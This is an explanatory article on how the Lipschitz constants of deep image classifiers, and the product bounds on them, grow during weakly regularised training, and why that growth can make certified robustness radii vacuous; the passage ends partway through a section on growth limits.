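# Lipschitz explosion in weakly regularised deep networks and why it makes worst-case robustness bounds vacuous

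## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it certify a prediction?

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. A small constant lets us prove that no small change to an image can alter the class the network assigns to it. Ordinary training produces networks with a large constant, and the upper bounds that are practical to compute are larger still, often so large that the proof doesn't cover any change a person could actually make to an image. Lipschitz explosion is the growth of the constant, or of the bounds on it, to very large values. This growth can occur over the course of training, and it can be exponential in the number of layers.

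Researchers want proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, pointed out that heuristic defences, which come without proofs, had been broken repeatedly, many of them soon after a major conference accepted the papers describing them. A proof covers every change up to a stated size, including changes made by attacks not yet invented.

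### The constant and the Jacobian

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and puts out a list of logits, one raw score per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Write f for the network, x and z for two inputs, and ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). The Lipschitz constant, in the definition that Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use, is the smallest L for which

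‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair x and z. The word "smallest" matters. If the inequality holds with L = 5, it also holds with 500. The number 500 is then an upper bound on the constant, which is true but weaker.

When the pairs range over all possible inputs, L is the global constant. When they range only over a stated neighbourhood, such as all images within distance 0.5 of one photograph, L is a local constant. For example, the function x² has a local constant of 2 between −1 and 1 but no finite global constant, because it keeps getting steeper. Networks built from ReLU layers, described below, do have a finite global constant. A local constant can never exceed the global one, which makes it attractive for proofs. However, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) stress in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a program must compute a local constant again for each new input,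 while a global bound computed once works for every input.

For a smooth function of one variable, L is the steepest slope. For a network, the counterpart of slope is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs at one point. Its steepness is its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector and equals its largest singular value. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3.

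The global Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere. It cannot be larger, because the straight line from x to z can be divided into tiny steps. Each step moves the output by at most the step's length times the largest norm, so together they move it by at most ‖x − z‖ times that norm. The constant cannot be smaller, because a tiny step from the point where the norm is largest, in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, moves the output by the step's length times a factor as close to that norm as one likes. The first argument needs the line to stay inside the region in question, so the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the equality for convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

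This equality lets us bound L from below with little computation. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compute the Jacobian at many inputs and keep the largest norm. The true constant is at least this large, but the network may be steeper between the samples, so this bound cannot prove robustness. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for all but small networks, so a proof needs an upper bound.

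### The product bound

The standard upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant comes from analysing the network one layer at a time. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a program that computes such bounds and used a program verifier to prove its code correct (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*).

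Before ReLU, the layer's outputs for two inputs x and z differ by W(x − z), because the bias cancels. By the definition of the spectral norm, this difference has length at most ‖W‖ · ‖x − z‖. ReLU then acts on each coordinate separately. It leaves the distance between two positive numbers unchanged, maps two negative numbers to zero, and brings a positive and a negative number closer together. Since it never increases the distance between two numbers, ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the whole layer has a constant of at most ‖W‖. Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, are also linear, so the same bound holds with the spectral norm of the whole convolution in place of ‖W‖.

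Now chain the layers. Inputs at distance d are at most ‖W₁‖ · d apart after one layer, at most ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · d apart after two, and so on. For a network of n layers,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

The product bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms, so it can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, a modest value, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for 10 layers and 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, for 50. Even a norm of 1.1 per layer gives a bound of 2.6 for 10 layers and 117 for 50.

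Shortcuts between layers do not keep the bound small. Many deep image networks are residual networks, in which each block adds its input x to the output φ(x) of its layers. Luo and colleagues note that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so the bound for a block is 1 plus the constant of φ. Even if φ has a constant of only 1, each block doubles the network's bound, and 50 blocks give the same 10¹⁵.

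The product equals the true constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU zeroes any part of it. This is unlikely, so the bound is usually well above the true value.

### From a constant to a certificate

The margin m of a prediction is the predicted class's logit minus the next highest logit. An attacker has to close that gap to change the prediction.

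If the attacker moves the input by a distance d, the vector of logits moves by at most L · d. The gap between the predicted class and any one rival depends only on their two logits. The attacker wants to lower the predicted class's logit and raise the rival's. Call these two changes u and v. They are entries in a vector no longer than L · d, so u² + v² ≤ (L · d)². Under that constraint, the gap shrinks most when the changes are equal and opposite, each of size L · d/√2, which reduces it by √2 · L · d. So if the logits are L-Lipschitz, the difference between any two of them has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 · L.

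Every rival starts at least m behind. None can catch up while √2 · L · d is less than m, so the prediction cannot change within the distance

r = m / (√2 · L).

This is the certified radius, and Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes one subtraction and one division.

An upper bound can replace L in the formula. The proof remains sound, though the certified radius may be smaller. If the number used is below the true constant, the radius may be too large and contain adversarial examples. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this by training an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halving the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubling those in its last, which leaves the network's Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. Because of a bug, software released by Leino and colleagues computed very small constants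 for this network and reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

A local bound can tighten the formula, since L need only hold inside the ball of inputs being certified. Bounding each difference of logits directly can also tighten it. If w_a and w_b are the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the logits of classes a and b, the difference between those logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ times the product of the earlier layers' norms. This is at most √2 times the product of all the layers' norms, and it can be much smaller when the two rows are similar.

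For example, an image classifier that takes pixel values between 0 and 1 might give a photograph the logits 7.1 for "cat", 4.3 for "dog" and 1.0 for "fox". The margin is 2.8, so if L = 10, the certified radius is 2.8/(√2 × 10), or about 0.198. Ordinary image files store each pixel value in steps of 1/255, about 0.0039. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay "cat" if a single value changes by up to 50 steps, or if about 2,500 values each change by one step.

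With the same margin and the product bound for 10 layers of norm 2, the radius falls to 2.8/1,448, or about 0.0019, which is half the smallest change the file format allows. With 50 layers it is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both radii are correct, but no altered image lies within either of them. A bound that is true but too weak to be useful is called vacuous. Such bounds were normal before the work of Tsuzuku and colleagues, who wrote that earlier certificates from global constants were orders of magnitude smaller than the pixel step, even for small networks. Their own improved bounds gave a median radius of 0.012 for a small, ordinarily trained network, while a standard attack on it typically needed a change of 0.97.

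A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Inputs close to the boundary between two classes can have only a small certified radius, because the margin shrinks to zero as an input approaches the boundary. The radius is also only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which may be many times farther away.

### Why L alone does not measure robustness

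If we multiply every logit of the cat classifier by 10, the logits become 71, 43 and 10, and the margin becomes 28. The outputs move ten times as far for any change in the input, so L rises from 10 to 100. The radius is 28/141.4, which is again 0.198. The ranking of the classes is unchanged at every input, so the predictions and adversarial examples are also unchanged.

Dividing all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes neither its accuracy nor its robustness. Béthune and colleagues point out that any network with a finite constant L can therefore be converted into an equally accurate and robust one with a constant of 1 by dividing its logits by L. So a cap on L does not by itself restrict which classifications a network can represent. To illustrate this, they trained a network with a constant of at most 1 until it fitted 99.96% of a set of small images with randomly assigned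 labels.

We can learn little from a network's Lipschitz constant of a million without knowing its margins, because the certificate depends on the ratio m/L. Rescaling the logits doesn't improve a vacuous certificate, since dividing them by 10¹⁵ divides both m and L by 10¹⁵ and leaves the ratio unchanged.

The certified radius depends on the units of the input, but not on those of the logits. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same classifier has a Lipschitz constant 255 times smaller and a radius 255 times larger for the same images, so radii can be compared only when they use the same input scale.

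### Cross-entropy, weight decay and normalisation

Rescaling does change the training loss. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the original logits give "cat" a probability of 0.94 and a loss of 0.061. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the loss to about 7 × 10⁻¹³. The network has improved greatly by the measure used in training, but its certified radius is unchanged.

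Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so weights stay large only if the loss keeps pushing them up. A weakly regularised network is one trained with little or no weight decay (about 0.0001 is common for image networks) and no constraint on the spectral norms of its layers.

Most deep networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations (the values passed between layers) to a standard mean and variance. During training, batch normalisation computes the mean and variance over a batch of examples, then multiplies each normalised feature by a learned scale γ. After training, it uses fixed averages of these statistics, so it becomes a linear layer that multiplies each feature by γ/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the stored variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors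 in absolute value. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 has a factor of about 10, which enters the product bound along with the weights.

Layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers, computes the mean and variance within each example. The rescaling therefore depends on the input, so no fixed matrix describes it. Luo and colleagues use the Jacobian of layer normalisation to show that its steepness grows without limit as the standard deviation of the example's activations approaches zero, unless a constant like ε keeps the divisor away from zero.

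## How large do the constants of ordinary networks become?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) gave the first layer-by-layer figures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also reported the discovery of adversarial examples. They bounded the norm of each layer of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and found that even the first convolutional layer could amplify a change to the image. These bounds cover one network after training. Tracking the constant during training takes far more computation, and Luo (2026), in the thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, still describes the subject as under-explored.

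Khromov and Singh made the most complete set of measurements. At intervals during training, they computed a sampled lower bound and the product bound, so the true constant lies between the two.

### Growth during training

Their simplest network has one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. They trained it on MNIST1D, a small synthetic data set modelled on handwritten digits, with 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. They used cross-entropy loss, no weight decay, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Over 83,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66, averaged over four runs. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew by a factor of 40 and the upper bound by a factor of 10.

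For one run at width 256 they also printed the lower bound itself:

| Epoch | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 3.76 |
| 5,000 | 7.97 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 |
| 50,000 | 19.39 |

The growth appears to keep slowing without levelling off, since the bound nearly doubled between epochs 10,000 and 50,000, although Khromov and Singh write that it seems to saturate late in training. From epoch 2,500 onwards, the lower bound grew roughly as the epoch number to the power 0.46 and the upper bound as the epoch number to the power 0.59, so each doubling of the training time multiplied the lower bound by about 1.4 and the upper bound by about 1.5. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 colour training images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes) also showed power-law growth, but slower, with exponents of 0.29 and 0.22.

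The upper and lower bounds stay fairly close in networks this shallow, because the product has only two weight matrices and little looseness can accumulate. The growth factors imply that the ratio of upper to lower bound hardly changed at width 256 and fell to about a quarter of its initial value at width 65,536.

Luo's thesis follows a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,766 epochs, much longer than usual. It tracks the product bound, which it calls the Lipschitz constant for short. By the end, the network classified 99.996% of the training images correctly but only 68.5% of the test images, and the bound was still rising slowly. So the growth doesn't stop when the network has fitted its data. In shorter runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, the bound did not always rise during the first 50 steps.

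### Deep image networks

Factors of 60 are modest compared with the enormous numbers that appear in deep networks. The standard example is ResNet50, a residual network with 50 layers. Khromov and Singh trained three copies on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They used an ordinary recipe of 90 epochs of SGD with momentum 0.9, cross-entropy loss, and a learning rate (the step size) that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. Weight decay was 0.0001, so these networks were weakly regularised in the sense used here, whereas the small ones had no regularisation at all.

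Before training, the upper bound was about 10²⁷, which is what 50 layers would give if each contributed a factor of about 3.5. During training, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grew to roughly 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound shows both kinds of Lipschitz explosion, because it is exponential in depth from the start and training then increases it further. Late in training, between epochs 60 and 90, the lower bound grew by a factor of about 1.2 and the upper bound by a factor of nearly 20, according to the fitted trends, though the fit for the upper bound is rough.

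This upper bound holds for the whole network because it accounts for the batch normalisation layers and the shortcuts as well as the weights.

The lower bound takes more work to obtain. For ImageNet, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for every training image would take nearly as much computation as retraining the network. Khromov and Singh therefore used a random sample of 200,000 images. To check how much sampling lowered the maximum, they computed the Jacobian norm at every ImageNet training image for a smaller network, a publicly available pretrained ResNet18. Random subsets of 200,000 images gave an average maximum of 249, about 11% below the full-set maximum of about 279. This shortfall hardly matters beside a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

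The figure of 279 measures how steep a trained ImageNet network is at real images, but it is only a lower bound on the global constant. Khromov and Singh also searched for steeper points between and around the images, and their results suggest that the steepness near the data is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

The maximum is also a poor estimate of the Jacobian norm at a typical image. In two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 and 56 layers, Khromov and Singh found that the norms were fairly small at most images and much larger at a few. In a 20-layer network of this type, misclassified images had large norms more often than correctly classified ones did. But the correlation between an image's loss and its Jacobian norm was only 0.03, so the loss is little help in finding the images with large norms.

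In *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, Than (2025) trained a ResNet18, a plain ten-layer ReLU network and EfficientNet-B3 (a more recent convolutional design) on CIFAR-10. Training ran for 100 epochs with weight decay of 0.0001 and used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. In all three networks, the spectral norms of the weight matrices often rose well above 1 during training. For ResNet18 their product reached about 10⁵⁰, equivalent to a norm of about 240 for each of the network's 21 weight matrices.

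The product of 10⁵⁰ measures how far the weights of that ResNet18 grew, but it is not a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It leaves out the 20 batch normalisation layers, and a normalisation layer that divides by a large standard deviation cancels much of the growth in the weights before it. It also ignores the network's shortcuts. For the ten-layer ReLU network, which has neither normalisation nor shortcuts, the same product is an upper bound.

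This is also why Than's figure for an 18-layer network is not comparable with Khromov and Singh's for a 50-layer one. The two figures differ in optimiser, data and input scale as well as in what the product includes. Than rescaled the images to length at most 1, while Khromov and Singh divided pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225.

Transformers are harder to place on the same scale. Khromov and Singh measured a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention layers, on ImageNet, using a sample of 50,000 images and a single run. They give only a lower bound, because standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. An upper bound is possible if the design limits the size of those inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports an upper bound of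 10²⁶⁴ for one language model, using a root-mean-square norm instead of Euclidean length.

### Depth and width

To isolate the effect of depth, Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, all with SGD and the same learning rate. From two hidden layers upwards, every added layer raised both the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Their fitted trends imply that going from two layers to five multiplied the upper bound by about 21 and the lower bound by about 6.

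Before training, the upper bound rose by only about a third over the same range of depths, and the lower bound fell to a tenth. Deeper networks were therefore flatter around the data than shallower ones before training but steeper afterwards, so randomly initialised networks are a misleading guide to how depth affects the lower bound after training.

Khromov and Singh describe the rise with depth as close to a power law. Their experiment covers four depths, too few to tell a power law from an exponential, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the exponential growth that the product formula allows. It does show that some of the increase is real, because the lower bound also rises, which can happen only if the network becomes steeper somewhere.

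Width behaves less simply. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with SGD, cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. Width here means the number of channels in the first layer, and later layers have two, four and eight times as many. For one run at each of six widths they printed the lower bound:

| Width | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
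| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

The constant peaks when the network has about as many weights as there are training images, which for these networks is about 50,000 weights, between widths 11 and 12. A much smaller network cannot fit all the images, and its constant stays lower. A network near the threshold can only just fit them, and its output has to change sharply to do so. A larger network can fit the same images in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

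As networks grow, the test loss often falls, climbs to a peak near the threshold, and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Khromov and Singh found that the Lipschitz bounds rose and fell along with it. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, both the upper and the lower bound peaked near the threshold. The pattern also appeared in fully connected networks, in vision transformers (for the lower bound), and with a different loss. However, in the fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, the upper bound seemed to start rising again at the largest widths.

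Having many weights does not by itself make a network steep. As the width of the convolutional networks rose from 10 to 40, their number of weights grew many times over, but the lower bound on their Lipschitz constant fell sevenfold. Extra depth is more likely to inflate the product bound than extra width, because only depth adds new factors to it.

### Data and labels

More training data made the networks steeper. Khromov and Singh trained the 256-unit network on 100, 500, 1,000 and 4,000 examples from MNIST1D. Their fitted trends imply that the lower bound grew about fourfold and the upper bound about sevenfold over that fortyfold increase in data. They attribute this to the function having to be more complicated to pass through more points. The growth was slower than proportional, and they tested only one small network, so extending the trend to data sets the size of ImageNet would be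 rash.

Wrong labels have a similar effect as long as the network can memorise them. If two nearly identical images carry different labels, a network that fits both must change its output over a very short distance. When there is more noise than the network can memorise, its Lipschitz constant can fall instead. For example, if labels of +1 and −1 are assigned by coin flips, a network too small to memorise them minimises its squared error by outputting 0 everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0.

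Khromov and Singh therefore expected the constant to rise with label noise while the network could still fit the labels, and to fall beyond that. They tested this by training convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled, in steps of 10%. The lower bound rose and fell as predicted. At every noise level it also rose and then fell with width, and more noise moved the peak towards wider networks. Even with random labels, the widest networks fit the data more smoothly than those closer to the threshold.

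The Lipschitz constant is hard to use as a gauge of how badly a network has overfitted, because a small constant can belong to a wide network that has memorised its labels smoothly or to a narrow one that has failed to fit them.

### Optimiser and loss

Changing the optimiser from SGD to Adam greatly raised the bounds in the 256-unit network on MNIST1D. Because Adam trains faster, Khromov and Singh compared the two again after each had reduced the gradient of the loss to about the same small size, which took Adam 1,100 epochs and SGD 83,000. Adam's bounds were still much higher, and its weights had travelled much farther in total during training.

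The experiment tests only one architecture and uses the same base learning rate, 0.005, for both optimisers. Because Adam rescales its steps, this rate can change the weights much more under Adam than under SGD, and a lower rate for Adam might have closed some of the gap. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Than's very large weight norms, which all come from networks trained with Adam.

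The choice of loss mattered less. Khromov and Singh found that the bounds also grew under squared-error loss and were only marginally lower than under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is an obvious possible cause of the growth because a network can reduce it by scaling up its logits. Squared error removes that incentive by giving the outputs fixed targets, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Even the small difference between the losses is uncertain, because Khromov and Singh state that both sets of networks used the same learning rate, but their detailed recipes list 0.005 for cross-entropy and 0.001 for squared error.

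When they measured the cross-entropy network's softmax probabilities instead of its logits, the difference was much larger and the lower bound fell sharply. Some reduction was certain, since Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and so at least halves the Jacobian norm at every input. The rest comes from inputs where the network is confident, because one probability is already close to 1 and even a large change in the logits barely moves it.

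## Why does training drive the constant up?

Cross-entropy loss drives the constant up because a network can bring the loss to zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This cause has the simplest proof, but the growth is slow and far too small to account for product bounds of 10⁴⁰. Most of their size must have other causes, chiefly that modest increases in each layer's weights multiply across many layers.

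### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum

Béthune and colleagues prove the divergence for a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a single logit f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The cross-entropy loss on an example x with label y is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is always positive and approaches zero only as y·f(x) tends to infinity.

Suppose that the average loss over a training set tends to zero, and that the set contains at least one example of each class, x₊ and x₋. No example can have a negative loss, so the loss on every single example must tend to zero too. This means that f(x₊) tends to +∞ and f(x₋) to −∞. The two inputs stay a fixed distance apart while their outputs move infinitely far apart. By definition, L is at least

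|f(x₊) − f(x₋)| / ‖x₊ − x₋‖,

so L tends to infinity as well. At least one weight matrix must then have an unbounded spectral norm, because otherwise the product bound would stay finite.

The argument works for any architecture, but it assumes that training drives the loss to zero. Weight decay, for example, prevents this by keeping the weights bounded.

Béthune and colleagues illustrate the problem with two training inputs, −1 and 1, labelled −1 and 1 respectively, and the model f(x) = Wx + b. With b = 0, any positive W classifies both correctly, and the loss on each is log(1 + e^(−W)). The loss keeps falling as W rises, so no value of W minimises it.

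In this example, gradient descent with very small steps makes W grow at the rate 1/(1 + e^W). Starting from W = 0, the solution satisfies W + e^W = t + 1, where t is the training time, so W is soon very close to log t. It reaches 9.2 at time 10⁴ and 18.4 at time 10⁸. The slope of f is W, so its Lipschitz constant is also W and grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

Meanwhile the classifier's robustness doesn't change, because the boundary between the classes stays at 0, a distance of 1 from each example. With a single logit, the certified radius is |f(x)|/L, which here is W/W = 1 throughout training. The √2 in the earlier formula comes from two logits changing at once.

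W grows slowly because gradient descent takes smaller steps as the loss flattens. Newton's method divides the slope of the loss by its curvature, and in this example it would raise W by slightly more than 1 at every step. Béthune and colleagues report that second-order methods diverge in 64-bit arithmetic. They suspect that shrinking gradients and 32-bit rounding errors have kept most practitioners from noticing that the loss has no minimum.

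They also trained a small convolutional network, without constraints, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The largest spectral norm among its layers grew fivefold over 25 epochs without levelling off, while validation accuracy stayed near 99%. The norm grew more with Adam than with SGD, even though Adam's learning rate was 100 times smaller. This measures one layer's norm, not L. If only that layer grew, the product bound rose fivefold, but if all four layers grew as much, it rose 625-fold.

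### How much growth the loss can force

The same proof gives a number at any finite stage of training. If the loss on an example is a small number ε, its logit lies about log(1/ε) from zero, on the correct side. Two oppositely labelled examples with this loss have logits about 2·log(1/ε) apart. If the examples are a distance d apart, then

L ≥ 2·log(1/ε) / d.

In the one-dimensional example, where d = 2, the constant is exactly this large. For networks with one logit per class, the factor of 2 becomes √2.

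At d = 1, L must be at least 18.4 to reach a loss of 10⁻⁴ and at least 36.8 to reach 10⁻⁸, so making the loss 10,000 times smaller only doubles the minimum L.

Computer arithmetic limits this effect. The smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and a loss that small requires L to be at least 1,490/d. Two different images in an ordinary file format are at least 1/255 apart, so the largest lower bound on L that this argument can give is about 380,000. The product bound for ResNet50 is more than 34 orders of magnitude larger.

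There is also direct evidence that cross-entropy does not fully explain the growth. Khromov and Singh saw almost as much growth with squared-error loss, even though a perfect fit to its fixed targets requires only that L be at least √2/d for two examples of different classes a distance d apart, however long training lasts.

### Margins grow along with the weights

Certificates depend on the ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the margin, so they need not become vacuous even if the constant grows without bound. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses how both quantities change during training for linear classifiers.

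Take a classifier f(x) = w·x, and data that some such classifier can separate perfectly. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, from any starting point and with a small enough fixed step size, gives

w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the shortest one for which y·(ŵ·x) is at least 1 on every training example. Of all boundaries through the origin that separate the classes, the one it defines is farthest from the nearest example.

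Training drives the constant up because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example contributes to the gradient with a weight of about e^(−y·f(x)). As the logits grow, the examples nearest the boundary outweigh the rest, so they alone determine the direction in which w moves. The steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, so their sum grows as log t.

Let γ be the greatest distance that any such boundary can have from its nearest example. The length of ŵ is 1/γ, so the Lipschitz constant, which here is the length of w, grows without bound as (log t)/γ. At the same time, the smallest certified radius on the training set tends to γ, the best that any classifier of this form could achieve.

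The loss falls as 1/t, but the shortfall in the radius falls only as 1/log t, so halving that shortfall requires squaring the number of training steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that late training mostly lengthens the weight vector while slowly turning it towards the maximum-margin direction.

Soudry and colleagues found a similar pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation:

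| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The training loss fell by a factor of more than 3,000 while the norm of the last layer only doubled. The validation loss more than doubled even though the network made fewer mistakes, because larger logits increase the loss on each remaining mistake.

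The theorem extends to some deeper models. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent finds the same direction in linear networks of any depth, meaning networks without nonlinearities such as ReLU. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2020) analyses networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cⁿ, such as an n-layer ReLU network without biases.

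Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough, ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, tends to infinity, but only about as fast as the n-th root of log t. From then on, a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin m/‖θ‖ⁿ never falls, where m is the smallest margin on the training set. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods in machine learning, Lyu and Li also observed this growth in fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR.

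This has a surprising consequence for the product bound. A matrix's spectral norm is never larger than the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the product of n such roots is largest when they are all equal. The product bound is therefore at most (‖θ‖/√n)ⁿ. Putting this in the formula for the certified radius shows that every training example has a radius of at least

(n^(n/2) / √2) · (m / ‖θ‖ⁿ).

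The last factor is the normalised margin. So in these networks, apart from the smoothing, the certificates on the training set cannot fall below a fixed value late in training, however large the product bound becomes.

The floor may itself be too low to be useful, because the theorem guarantees only that the normalised margin doesn't shrink. In a deep network, m can be tiny compared with ‖θ‖ⁿ from the moment the network first classifies the training examples correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover test images. Biases, shortcuts and normalisation layers break the scaling property it depends on, so it doesn't apply to ResNet50. The optimiser matters too. In a two-dimensional example, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam reached a different boundary from gradient descent, one that separated the classes but didn't maximise the Euclidean margin.

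### Close examples with different labels

In the forced-growth formula, halving the distance between two examples doubles the minimum L, and so does squaring the loss. A single pair of nearly identical inputs with different labels can therefore raise that minimum more than a very long training run does.

Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network on points from three overlapping clusters in a square with sides of length 10. Some points of one class lay among those of another, and training continued until the network classified every point correctly. They then computed the Jacobian norm at a million points spread across the square. The largest value, about 144, occurred near the boundary between classes, where the output has to change over a short distance.

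Wrong labels create more pairs of neighbouring images with different labels, but ordinary images may be too far apart for this to matter much. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to memorise random labels on CIFAR-100, so an image's nearest neighbour nearly always had a different label. With a loss designed to enlarge margins, the network still classified 99.8% of the images as labelled, and 91% robustly at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With cross-entropy, it classified 38% robustly at that radius.

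This result suggests that fitting complicated labels does not inevitably make certificates small. Useful radii were possible on the training images even with random labels, and how close the network came to them depended heavily on the loss. The result does not extend to certificates on new images, since no network can predict random labels.

### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), prove that a network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose there are N training examples with D input dimensions each, labels between −1 and 1, and a network with p parameters. If the network fits the training labels better than their noise level by a fixed amount, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

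√(N · D / p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise and on how far below it the error is.

The theorem needs three assumptions. First, the labels must contain noise, so that even the best possible prediction from the input has some error. Second, the inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Third, the parameters must be bounded, and a small change in them must not change the output too much.

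The proof is a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function is nearly constant over the data, so its chance of matching the noise in N labels is roughly e^(−ND/L²). A family therefore needs about e^(ND/L²) functions before one is likely to succeed. A family with p parameters holds roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so p must be at least about ND/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

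About N parameters are typically enough to fit N labels, but at that size the law implies a constant of at least about √D. Lowering this bound to order 1 takes about N · D parameters, D times as many. This agrees with the measurements in which networks just large enough to fit their data were the steepest and wider ones were smoother. The law gives only a lower bound, though, so training a large network may still not find a smooth solution.

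For ResNet50 on ImageNet, N is about 1.2 million, D is 150,528 and p is about 26 million, so the formula gives roughly 80 for images of length 1. Khromov and Singh's inputs are nearly 400 times longer, which lowers the requirement to about 0.2. They measured Jacobian norms in the hundreds on a smaller network, so a shortage of parameters can't explain much of the constants seen on ImageNet. The estimate is crude because real images may not satisfy isoperimetry and most ImageNet labels are not very noisy, but both would weaken the law's requirement further.

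### Distance travelled and multiplication across layers

The causes so far put lower limits on L, but Khromov and Singh also derive an upper limit on how fast it can grow. If the learning rate is η and no gradient has norm greater than B, one step of SGD moves the weights by at most ηB, and T steps move them by at most ηBT. A matrix's spectral norm can't change by more than the distance the matrix moves. They conclude that their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to ηBT.

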